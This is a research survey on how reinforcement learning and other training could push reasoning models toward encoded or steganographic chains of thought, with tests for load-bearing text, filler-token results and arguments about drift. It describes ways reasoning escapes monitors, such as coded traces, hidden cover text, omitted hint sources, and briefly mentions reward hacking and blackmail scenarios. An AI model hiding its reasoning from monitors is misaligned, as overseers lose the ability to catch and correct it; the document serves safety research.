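# Training conditions that could push models toward encoded reasoning

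## Reasoning traces, how they are trained, and what counts as encoded

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The trace is ordinary text that the model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, just as it produces the answer. Special markers separate the two so that software can show or hide the trace. The programmer Armin Ronacher gives the example of the open-weight model GPT-OSS, whose output has one channel labelled "analysis" for the trace and another labelled "final" for the reply.

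People can follow most reasoning traces today, but a model could learn to reason in private abbreviations, or in sentences that seem to be about something else, and still reach correct answers. Encoded reasoning is reasoning that the model uses but its readers cannot follow. Developers worry that some ways of training models could produce it unintentionally.

### Why the steps end up on the page

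Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and across to later tokens, but never from a late layer back to an early one. A result computed in a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the trace, which the model uses as working memory.

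Complexity theory makes this more precise. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed-depth circuit can solve by doing many operations in parallel. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gives composing permutations and tracing connections through a graph as standard examples of problems outside TC⁰. Writing a long enough trace removes this limit.

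This is also why developers read traces. If a dangerous plan takes many dependent steps, some of the planning should appear in the text, where a monitor (a person, program or model that reads traces for signs of unwanted behaviour) can catch it. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting a flaw in their reward have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" first. Researchers have also used traces to find broken tests and to notice when a model has realised it is being evaluated. Models write some of this reasoning because they cannot do the task without it. The rest comes only from a tendency to think out loud, which training could remove without hurting performance. Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the trace only has to contain information useful to the model and may not be readable to anyone else.

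### Where training touches the trace

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues credit recent advances in reasoning to training a model first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. Developers usually fine-tune the model on examples between these two stages.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human text. It does not yet produce reasoning traces, but it learns the patterns of language that its later traces start from.

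In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply worked examples, each with a question, a trace and an answer. Training raises the probability of every token in the examples, so the model copies whatever form they have. Developers call this distillation when another model wrote the traces. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to deliberately build a model with encoded reasoning. They rewrote the traces in 5,000 examples per task with a fixed codebook, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on both the coded traces and the answers. The model learned to reason in the code.

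In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it is trained on. It attempts a problem, a grader (a program or model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In outcome-only reinforcement learning, the grader checks the final result and ignores the trace. Process supervision rewards or penalises what the trace contains. The model uses the same weights to produce the trace and the answer, so Korbak and colleagues expect that training the answer to look good could also change the trace indirectly, an effect known as spillover.

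One formula covers most of these arrangements:

r = r_task − λ · p_trace

Here r_task is the reward for the result, p_trace is a penalty computed from the trace, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With λ = 0, the training is outcome-only. The formula describes a length penalty if p_trace counts tokens, and process supervision if it counts forbidden words or a monitor's alarms. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) set λ = 1 and penalize particular strings. The formula has no term for whether a human can understand the trace unless a developer includes one in p_trace.

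Most reinforcement learning of this kind uses a policy gradient. In its simplest form, the update to the model's weights θ after one attempt is proportional to

(r − b) · Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t, πθ is the probability the model gives that token, and b is a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts at the same problem. The factor (r − b) is the same for every token. Suppose the model makes four attempts, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The baseline is 0.5, so every token in a correct attempt gets pushed up with weight 0.5. If one of those attempts contained a stray word in the middle of the sums, the stray word gets the same weight as the sums.

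This partly corrects itself over many attempts, because a word that appears equally often in failures and successes gets pushed down about as much as up. But the cancellation is noisy, and it fails for any word that happens to appear more often in successes without contributing to them. Outcome-only training also doesn't penalize useless words, so nothing steadily removes them. A length penalty does, but it discourages useful words too. Some variants assign credit more finely. Skaf and colleagues note that a penalty can apply to forbidden strings as they appear, instead of to the whole attempt.

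### One problem, five traces

Several things can go wrong with a trace, and writers often don't distinguish between them. Suppose a crate holds 14 boxes of 6 pens, nine pens are broken, and a model is asked how many pens work.

| Outcome | What the model writes | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | 14 × 6 = 84. 84 − 9 = 75. | The written steps |
| Encoded reasoning | AD F HD. HD I GE. | The written steps, in a code where A is 1, B is 2, and so on up to J for 0 |
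| Omission | 14 × 6 = 84. Some boxes run short, so take off 12. 72. | The written steps, bent by a note in the prompt that a colleague counted 72 |
| Silent reasoning | . . . . . . 75. | Computation in the model's activations |
| Meaningless text beside readable reasoning | 14 × 6 = 84 lantern lantern. Parcel hence 84 − 9 = 75. | The sums; the stray words do nothing |

These cases differ in whether the text is load-bearing, meaning that the model uses it to reach the answer, so changing the text changes the answer. Encoded reasoning is unreadable and load-bearing, while the stray words in the last row are unreadable but the model doesn't use them. A reader who finds gibberish in a trace can't tell which it is just by looking. For example, *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training runs on mathematics that ended with high accuracy and nonsensical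 tokens in the traces, but that result alone doesn't show that the tokens encoded reasoning.

Omission is harder to see because the trace still reads normally, and the written steps can still affect the answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, took 40 multiple-choice problems on which a hint swayed a 14-billion-parameter model, and picked for each a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted growing portions of that trace into a prompt with no hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the portion grew, usually with no single sentence responsible for the shift. The written steps carried the bias but left out its source. A monitor looking for the hint would miss it, even though the trace is not encoded.

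A model can also reason silently and still write a readable, correct trace. If the model had settled on 75 before it wrote "14 × 6 = 84", it didn't need the written steps to reach its answer. The trace is then an after-the-fact justification, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning.

### Dots in place of thoughts

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues replaced a model's traces with strings of dots, like the row in the table, and found no gain in accuracy over answering immediately. Pfau and colleagues later showed that dots can improve accuracy. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. On lists of twelve, a small transformer trained from scratch scored 66%, close to guessing, when it had to answer immediately, and 100%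 when a row of dots came before the answer.

The dots help because each one gives the model another column of layers to compute in. Working in parallel, each dot can add up one pair of inputs, and in the next layer it can check whether a third input completes the sum. The final token can then look across all the dots for a match. A dot can't pass a result back to the first layer, because the token is the same whatever the result was. Filler therefore doesn't let the model compute more steps in series, and transformers with filler stay inside TC⁰.

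The small model had difficulty learning to use the dots. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on longer lists, no better than without dots. It succeeded when half the training data spelled out a parallel solution, but failed when the worked solutions were serial, as most human reasoning is. Pfau and colleagues concluded that models at the time were unlikely to benefit from the dots.

That conclusion has not held for larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, with no special training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, though these varied considerably with the model, the task and the choice of filler. Reinforcement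 learning meant to strengthen the effect made the trained model write some kinds of filler much more often than others, but produced no benefit that lasted at test time. So far, the ability seems to emerge more readily from scale than from targeted training.

None of this is encoded reasoning, because the dots hold no message to decode. Brauer and colleagues could still recover the computation's intermediate values from the models' activations in 82 to 94% of cases, though they had chosen tasks with clear intermediate values.

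### Two meanings of "steganographic"

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that an observer does not notice there is one. The word has more than one meaning when applied to traces. Skaf and colleagues call a trace steganographic to a given monitor if the monitor fails to detect the reasoning and specific tokens in the trace are load-bearing. A trace that gets past a simple word filter may be obvious to a human, in which case it is steganographic only to the filter. The traces in their experiments, where models replaced penalised words with substitutes, count as steganographic under this definition.

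Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, use a stricter definition. The text must appear to reason about one topic while the model uses it to reason about another. On the pen problem, "AD F HD. HD I GE." would fail because it is visibly odd. "Herons dive. Geese eat." could pass because it reads as a remark about birds, while its initials spell HD and GE, which are 84 and 75. Schulz and colleagues would classify the first version as encoded reasoning, as they do the work of Skaf and colleagues. They also distinguish steganographic messaging, in which a model hides a value it already has and doesn't use the hidden text to compute anything. *NEST* (2026) makes a similar distinction, requiring that the model encode and decode within a single generation and that the hidden computation depend on the covering text.

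Whether anyone has seen steganographic reasoning emerge from reinforcement learning against a monitor depends on which of the two definitions is used. Skaf and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 under the first definition, but what they demonstrated is easier than what the second requires. Schulz and colleagues found that the harder skill was much slower to learn. It seems clearest to use "encoded" for the broad class and "steganographic" for encoded reasoning with an innocent-looking cover.

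### Tests for load-bearing text

To draw any of these distinctions, we need to know whether the model uses the text. Lanham and colleagues introduced four tests for this that most later work builds on. In each test, researchers alter the trace and check whether the answer changes.

Truncation means cutting the trace short and prompting the model to answer early. If the early answer matches the final one, the remaining steps were unnecessary. Lanham and colleagues found that the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems but less than 10% of the time on grade-school science questions. Truncation is good at exposing post-hoc reasoning, but it can't show whether reasoning is encoded, because removing a coded step affects the answer just as much as removing a plain one.

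To test for a code, another model can paraphrase the trace, keeping the meaning but changing the words. Accuracy should hold steady if the reasoning is plain and fall if it depends on particular words or punctuation. In 2023, paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, which was decent evidence that the model under test was not using a code of that sort. The test may miss a code if the paraphraser leaves an odd symbol unchanged, and it may make plain reasoning look encoded if the paraphraser garbles a precise calculation.

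Filler replacement swaps the trace for dots or irrelevant text. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the trace's content, though it may have needed the extra positions to compute. The length of the filler therefore matters. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single ellipsis and scores the trace as faithful if the answer changes. This removes both the content and the extra positions, so a changed answer doesn't show which of the two the model relied on.

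Liu and colleagues combined these ideas into three scores. Each compares the probability p₀ of the model's original answer with its probability p₁ after an intervention, through the ratio (log p₀ − log p₁) / −(log p₀ + log p₁), with the sign reversed for paraphrase. The pattern across the three should separate the cases:

| Kind of trace | Remove it | Paraphrase it | Swap in an unrelated trace of equal length |
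|---|---|---|---|
| Readable and used | Answer becomes less likely | Little change | Answer becomes less likely |
| Encoded | Answer becomes less likely | Answer becomes less likely | Answer becomes less likely |
| Silent, using the trace's positions | Answer becomes less likely | Little change | Little change |
| Post-hoc | Little change | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

Liu and colleagues deliberately trained models into each condition, and these models mostly showed the expected pattern. But the paraphrase signal was clearest early in training and tended to fade later, which is a weakness in a test meant to catch established codes. Removing or swapping a trace can also lower accuracy simply because the model rarely encountered that situation in training.

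In the most direct test, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, alter one step of a correct trace, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. The model may carry on as if the error were not there, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. With altered numbers, a 9-billion-parameter model followed the error about 4% of the time on grade-school mathematics and 64.5% of the time on a harder arithmetic task. How much a model's answer depends on its trace therefore varies with the task, and results from easy problems are weak evidence about hard ones.

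Corruption tests can overstate or understate how much a model relies on its reasoning trace. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that corrupting the last third of a finished trace lowered a small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points when the trace ended with a line stating the answer. When that line was removed and all the working was kept, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Much of the apparent reliance on late steps was the model copying the stated answer. This effect was almost absent in a 32-billion-parameter model. Garcia recommends first measuring how well the model does from the question alone, then finding where the trace states its answer, and then corrupting every position in turn.

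Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with a more invasive method, activation patching. They ran the model on a variant of the problem with one step's value changed, copied the internal activations at that step into the original run, and checked whether the answer switched to the one the new value implied. Editing the text switched the answer 88% of the time, and patching did so 77% of the time. Their smaller model also relied less on its stated steps as problems grew longer, the opposite of the trend Jia and Mu report. Different measures may explain some of the disagreement. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer as a followed error, while patching succeeds only if it produces the specific answer the new value implies.

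Macar and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction. In scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone, inserting sentences written by hand into the trace had little effect, while replacements sampled from the model itself sometimes eliminated the behaviour. Deleted ideas also tended to return a few sentences later, so a single deletion could make an important step seem to have no effect. The two results are compatible because the edited value in a lookup puzzle may be the only copy of what the model needs, whereas the model can easily regenerate a plan to blackmail someone.

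Schulz and colleagues use two checks together to test a suspected code. The model must do better with the trace than without it, and corrupting one coded value must change later ones. Without the first check, a model that solves the problem silently and then writes the results in code would be mistaken for one that reasons in code. Passing both checks establishes only that the model relies on the text to solve the problem. Whether the text is unreadable is a separate question that depends on who is reading it.

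## Why natural-language habits may keep traces readable

Outcome-only training does not score traces for readability, yet models trained this way mostly write traces that people can follow. Some researchers think this happens for four reasons, at least where nobody penalises what the trace contains: models bring habits from pretraining, reinforcement learning samples a limited range of text, a model would have to learn to write and read a code together, and the KL penalty, a training term, holds the model near its starting point.

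### English as the starting point

According to Korbak and colleagues, language models learn a strong "natural language prior" in pretraining, so they tend to use words in a trace much as people do. The paper combines this habit with the transformer's need for written working memory to define an "externalized reasoning property". The second half of the definition reads, "By default, humans can understand this chain of thought." Unlike the need for working memory, this readability is only an observation about current models, and Korbak and colleagues warn that it might not hold for future ones.

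Outcome-only reinforcement learning neither favors nor penalizes English. If a plain trace and a coded trace both lead to 75 in the pen problem, they earn the same reward. So if a model almost always starts out in English, the reward doesn't push it to switch.

*The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, draws on how people solve hard problems. They often invent notation, as they did for calculus, but they add it to a language they already have. Lojban, an invented language meant to be less ambiguous than ordinary ones, has not featured in important scientific discoveries. 1a3orn also thinks a model could become much terser without leaving English, because a good essay by Orwell or Mandelbrot is far denser than a typical trace and people can still read it. On this account, the clipped passages in some traces imitate human note-taking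 rather than mark the start of a private language.

Commenters on the essay pointed out a weakness in the comparison with people. Human languages stay fairly regular because people have to understand each other, but a trace may have no reader except the model that wrote it.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It tracked the language of traces during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. As the models got better at reasoning, their traces drifted towards the language that dominated pretraining. Harder tasks increased the drift. Rewarding the models for staying in the target language reduced it but also lowered performance.

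This fits the idea that models return to the medium they handle best. But it also suggests that rewarding correct answers can influence which medium models use, because they seem to score better in the dominant language. The same pressure would favour an unreadable medium if one ever worked better than English.

Models also have difficulty changing their traces on request. None of the frontier models in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) followed such instructions more than 15.4% of the time. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues have since found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase this ability.

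### What sampling can reach

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen text that the model produces. Suppose a training run draws 640 samples a step, and either a synonym or a code would get around a banned word. If the model writes the synonym with a probability of 1%, the synonym appears about six times a step. If it writes the code with a probability of one in a million, the code appears about once in 1,560 steps. The model therefore produces the synonym about 10,000 times as often as the code.

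A single appearance of encoded reasoning may not have much effect either. If the baseline is the average reward and every attempt at a problem succeeds, training doesn't reinforce the encoded attempt. To become more common, encoded reasoning has to succeed on problems where some plain-language attempts fail.

The experiments in *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, which contributed to the work of Skaf and colleagues, support this argument. A 3-billion-parameter model had to track a coin through a series of flips, and it lost reward for writing "Heads", "Tails", "H" or "T". Almost any other pair of letters would have worked. Although the researchers chose settings to encourage exploration, the model learned to do the task while avoiding the penalty in only one of three final runs.

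Successful runs often plateaued before improving sharply. Training went faster the more ready-made coded solutions the researchers inserted into the batches. The model also learned quickly and consistently when the prompt suggested a substitution, such as "Sun" for heads. The main obstacle seems to have been finding a code. In a multiplication task, where the banned symbol had familiar synonyms, the model repeatedly found one.

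These were small models on narrow tasks, and the argument weakens with scale. A run with a thousand times as many samples would produce the one-in-a-million code every step or two. The odds also change during training. A model that has learned one abbreviation may be more likely to produce a stranger one, and could gradually reach a code it would almost never have written at the start.

### Half a code earns nothing

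To reason in a private code, a model must write coded steps and then use them correctly when it produces later tokens. Each skill raises reward only if the model already has the other, which makes a new code hard to learn.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a model always answers a yes-or-no question correctly after a plain trace, and can only guess without one. After a coded trace, it reads the code correctly with probability d and guesses otherwise. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the coded trace earns on average

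d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2

while the plain trace earns 1. Unless d is already 1, the code earns less. Training therefore makes the code rarer, which leaves the model fewer chances to learn to read it.

This changes if training penalizes plain traces. With a penalty of c, writing in code becomes worthwhile once (1 + d)/2 is greater than 1 − c, which means d > 1 − 2c. If c = 0.2, the model must be able to read its code correctly just over 60% of the time.

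The argument also fails for codes that the model can already read. A model that learned French in pretraining can use a French word immediately, and many abbreviations are as easy to read as to write. Guo and colleagues found in *All Code, No Thought* that models tend to reason better in ciphers that are more common in pretraining data, and that they can lose accuracy when reasoning even in ciphers they translate well.

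The coin experiment used a relatively easy code. Swapping one word for another leaves the structure of the reasoning intact, so the model has little to learn before it can read the result. That may be why it learned so quickly once the prompt suggested a swap. The chicken-and-egg problem is a better defence against codes unlike anything in pretraining, which are probably also the hardest codes for a monitor to read.

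### How firmly a KL penalty holds

Some developers add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. It charges the model for moving away from the output probabilities of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. With π for the trained model's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's, training tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

where y is a complete output, r(y) is its reward, both averages are over outputs from the trained model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives the optimal policy:

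π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

To compare a coded trace with its English equivalent, we can divide one probability by the other:

π*(code)/π*(English) = [π_ref(code)/π_ref(English)] · exp((r_code − r_English)/β)

If the two traces earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, and the code stays as rare as it was in the reference model. The KL penalty therefore strengthens the argument from indifference. A reward that treats both styles equally doesn't push the model out of English, but it also doesn't bring the model back if noisy updates move it away. Adding the penalty means that the optimum keeps the reference model's preference for English.

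The penalty is much less effective if the code gets more reward than English. Suppose the reference model finds the code a million times less likely than English. For the code to become as likely as English, exp((r_code − r_English)/β) must equal 10⁶, so its extra reward must be β · ln(10⁶), or about 13.8β. At β = 0.001, that is only about 0.014. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and we hold the success rate in each style fixed, the code becomes as likely as English by solving about 1.4 more problems in every hundred.

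A larger β greatly increases the extra reward the code would need. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) used β = 0.03 with the same kind of reward to train small transformers, and at that setting the code would need an extra 0.41. At β = 0.1 it would need an extra 1.38, which is impossible when the reward only runs from 0 to 1.

The result also depends on how unlikely the whole trace is. If a trace contains 200 coded tokens, each a thousand times less likely than the plain alternative, the whole trace is 10⁶⁰⁰ times less likely than the English one. It would then need an extra reward of 1.38 even at β = 0.001. A consistent code would probably need much less, because a model predicts each token from the ones before it. Once the model has written S for heads several times, another S is no longer unlikely. The penalty therefore discourages a few repeated substitutions much less than it discourages traces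 that are strange throughout.

All of this describes the optimum, which training may never reach. Training can reinforce a high-reward code only after the model samples it, and a small β does not make that happen sooner.

### Monitorability as a side effect

If these arguments are right, outcome-only training should not make traces much harder to monitor. Several experiments have found that it makes them easier to monitor, especially early in training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, investigated when this happens.

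They trained two small models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, which could already write long reasoning traces. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, with a small bonus for using the right format. The training problems covered mathematics, code, science and instruction following, in which a program checks whether the answer meets stated constraints. Most runs lasted 800 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 128 problems per step, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. A code with a fixed one-in-a-million chance per attempt would therefore have appeared only once or twice in a run.

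Xiong and colleagues measured monitorability mainly by adding misleading hints to test questions. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. A 32-billion-parameter monitor then read the model's output and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score, taken from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate.

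The score also corrects for answers that would have matched the hint anyway. Suppose a model picks B in 10% of attempts without a hint and 50% with a hint toward B. The hint then accounts for 80% of the hinted B answers. If the monitor flags 40% of all the hinted B answers, its adjusted true positive rate is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If it also clears 90% of the attempts that the hint didn't sway, the score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

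The average gains across both models on science, code and general-knowledge tests were:

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best score in the first 300 steps, so random variation would make them somewhat positive even without a real trend. Even so, the gains weren't universal, as training the larger model on science made it harder to monitor on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance. Better task performance also didn't reliably go with better monitorability.

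Instruction-following data seemed to help most. Xiong and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, then for 600 steps on instruction following alone. The smaller model peaked at 0.566, compared with 0.420 without instruction-following data, and the larger model peaked at 0.639, compared with 0.542. The runs with instruction following were also longer, which may account for some of the difference.

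The smaller model's monitorability also depended on the difficulty of its training problems, averaging 0.39 after 400 steps on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after 400 steps on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that it solved the hard problems too rarely to learn consistent patterns of reasoning. Raising the maximum response length in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29, although performance improved slightly. Both models were also less monitorable on harder test questions. These results seriously limit the optimistic reading, because developers most want to monitor models on difficult tasks that require a lot of reasoning.

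The gains may not mean that the models relied more on their traces. Monitorability tended to rise with the model's attention to the prompt and to fall with attention from the answer to the trace. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt may simply mention the hint more often. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability.

They checked this by changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and testing whether the final answer changed with it. This measure mostly agreed with the monitorability score for the larger model, but the agreement varied more between tasks for the smaller one. A weakness of the check is that a small model may just copy the stated answer, as Garcia found.

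The hint test mainly tests for omission. A coded trace should also score badly, because the monitor couldn't find the hint in it, so rising scores are mild evidence that these runs didn't produce codes. We can't infer much from them about larger models or much longer training. The benefit also depends on rewarding the right thing. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that traces become harder to monitor when the reward fails to capture what developers want.

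## Why continued optimisation may make traces unreadable

Habits from pretraining explain why a model starts out writing readable traces, but they don't guarantee that its traces will stay readable through a much longer training run. Traces may become unreadable because English suits human speakers, and a model could probably find something that suits it better. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether anyone else can read the working. The change can be gradual, as training can reinforce one small departure from ordinary English and then another that builds on it. Developers also keep scaling up reinforcement learning, and they pay for every token a model writes.

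### English as a working medium

*Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* has an imaginary capabilities researcher argue that human-readable text surely isn't the most efficient way to express thoughts. Much of an English sentence is there to help another person follow it, and a model may not need that help.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost when a model reasons in text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. The activations behind that token consist of thousands of numbers, each of which takes about as many bits to store as the token, so the written text omits nearly all of that information.

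This is mostly an argument for neuralese, long chains of reasoning passed between steps as activations rather than text. It is a much weaker argument for a private written language, because a coded token also carries at most 17 bits. A code's only advantage would be using those bits more fully than English, in which a reader can predict many of the words.

The post gives six arguments for a transition to neuralese and seven against, and does not pick a side. One of the arguments against also applies to written codes. Nearly all training text is in natural language, and a useful model must still write essays and emails for people, so reasoning in a private medium would add the extra work of translating back. Schulz (2025) makes much the same point in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. This obstacle seems modest, since models already handle dozens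 of human and programming languages.

### A reward with no reader

Korbak and colleagues are concerned because reinforcement learning on outcomes lacks the human contribution of older methods, in which people wrote or judged nearly all the data that shaped a model. *13 Arguments* describes how quickly this kind of training has grown. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for later training, but xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply equal amounts for both.

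Korbak and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, list drift under continued optimisation as one of four ways to lose readable traces. The others are process supervision, spillover from training on the final answers, and architectures that reason in activations. Of the four, only drift could happen in an ordinary transformer rewarded only for correct answers.

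The paper's evidence for drift came from older systems. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), models that learned from reward alone drifted furthest from the structure of English, although a KL penalty limited the drift. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) used a translation game that rewarded intermediate messages only if communication succeeded, and the messages also drifted. Adding a reward for fluent English reduced the drift but did not preserve what the words meant, which is worrying for anyone who plans to check traces by how natural they look. However, the text in both experiments passed between agents, and neither used models with pretraining comparable to a current model's.

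Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to prove the point in general. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P_HL(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where P_HL is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for a problem x, π is the model's distribution, and D_KL is the KL divergence between them. They prove that outcome-only training puts no upper limit on this quantity. Supervised fine-tuning does, because the model has to keep fitting a fixed set of examples. They also prove that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward.

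The first of these theorems shows only that drift can happen, and Sullivan and Koller say this doesn't mean training causes drift. The measure also grows without limit whenever a model stops producing something that people sometimes write, so a model that always solved the pen problem in the same two lines of arithmetic would score as having drifted a long way.

The theorem about reward has a similar weakness, since the drift it requires can come entirely from the answers. Suppose people get the pen problem wrong 10% of the time. Even if a model's traces match people's exactly, its drift is at least 0.14 if it gets the problem wrong 1% of the time, and at least 1.06 if it gets it wrong once in a million attempts. Sullivan and Koller reply that on tasks people can't solve, a correct answer after an ordinary human trace would mean that the trace's meaning had changed. But the model could also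 write a new and correct argument in plain English, as mathematicians do when they prove something new.

A better reason to worry is that graders may reward some languages more than others, even when their designers don't intend it. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) examined a model trained on tasks in English and several Indian languages, where graders for some tasks accepted any answer with the right machine-readable fields. Among attempts at the same prompt that differed in script, answers in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. The study measured answers, not traces, and offers the link between reward and language drift as a hypothesis.

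### Building a code in small steps

The objection that half a code earns nothing compared a fully coded trace with a plain one. A gradual path changes the comparison. Take a yes-or-no question and a trace that is plain except for one abbreviation, which saves k tokens. The model reads the abbreviation correctly with probability d and otherwise has to guess, so using it costs (1 − d)/2 in expected reward. If each token costs λ, the abbreviation pays when

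kλ > (1 − d)/2

With λ = 0.0005 and a saving of 20 tokens, the left side is 0.01, and the model must read the abbreviation correctly more than 98% of the time. That is hard with a new symbol but easy with many ordinary ways of shortening text. For example, leaving out "so now we need to" before each of four steps saves about 20 tokens and loses nothing. As the terser style becomes common, the model gets practice at reading it, and an even terser style may then meet the accuracy requirement.

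So small steps answer the objection, provided that something rewards them. If λ is zero, the abbreviation is neutral at best, and training will not favour it without another incentive. A cap on response length also rewards brevity, because an attempt that hits the cap before finishing gets no reward, and a new notation might help the model solve more problems.

It is less clear that such steps make traces unreadable. If pretraining lets a model read a shorthand at first sight, a monitor with similar pretraining can probably read it too. But traces can become unreadable to the monitor if many steps accumulate and the monitor stays the same. Developers might be able to prevent this by updating the monitor from successive versions of the model.

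Another gradual route requires no initial loss of performance, because the strange text appears beside plain reasoning instead of replacing it, so the model doesn't need to be able to read it. A commenter on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* expects that, with enough training, models would begin to use such gibberish "just because it's already there". At first the gibberish would do nothing. Later the model would make some use of it, though plain words would work as well. Eventually removing it would lower accuracy. The runs in that post seem to have reached only the first stage, and training would do little to remove the plain reasoning until there was pressure to use fewer tokens.

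### Tasks the model cannot yet do

Sullivan and Koller think drift is a side effect of learning something new. When a model can already solve a task some of the time, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does. When it can't, it has to learn new behaviour, and the way it writes may change too.

The researchers ran the test on grade-school mathematics with three small models, training each from five random seeds with reinforcement learning and five with supervised fine-tuning. To measure readability, they gave other models the start of a trace, without the question, and had them guess the original model's final answer. In the table, a negative number means that traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from supervised fine-tuning.

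| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Readability gap, outside models | Readability gap, same model from other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Qwen, the only model that could already do much of the task, was also the only one that showed no drift. Comparing versions with similar accuracy barely changed the gaps for outside models. Llama and Gemma runs from different seeds also had trouble following each other's traces, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction.

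The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it rests on three models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. Muddled reasoning in plain English would also score badly on this test. In one trace that Sullivan and Koller quote, the model confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which looks more like a mistake than a dialect. They also cut off responses at 256 tokens, so pressure to be brief may have contributed.

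If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain why Xiong and colleagues saw monitorability improve, since their models could already write long reasoning traces before training began. It would also mean that the risk is greatest on problems current models can't solve, which is where developers most want to use reinforcement learning.

### A new language or a thinner trace

"Unreadable" can describe two different outcomes. The trace might change its language and become encoded reasoning, or it might stay in English but show less of the reasoning, because the model omits steps or reasons silently.

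Schulz compares linguistic drift to the way isolated populations come to speak differently, and distinguishes it from two other kinds of encoded reasoning, steganography and "alien reasoning". In alien reasoning, the words are familiar but the concepts are not, so the trace reads like an advanced proof to someone without mathematical training. Schulz suggests that a KL penalty could favour steganography, because it discourages strange words more than ordinary words with shifted meanings.

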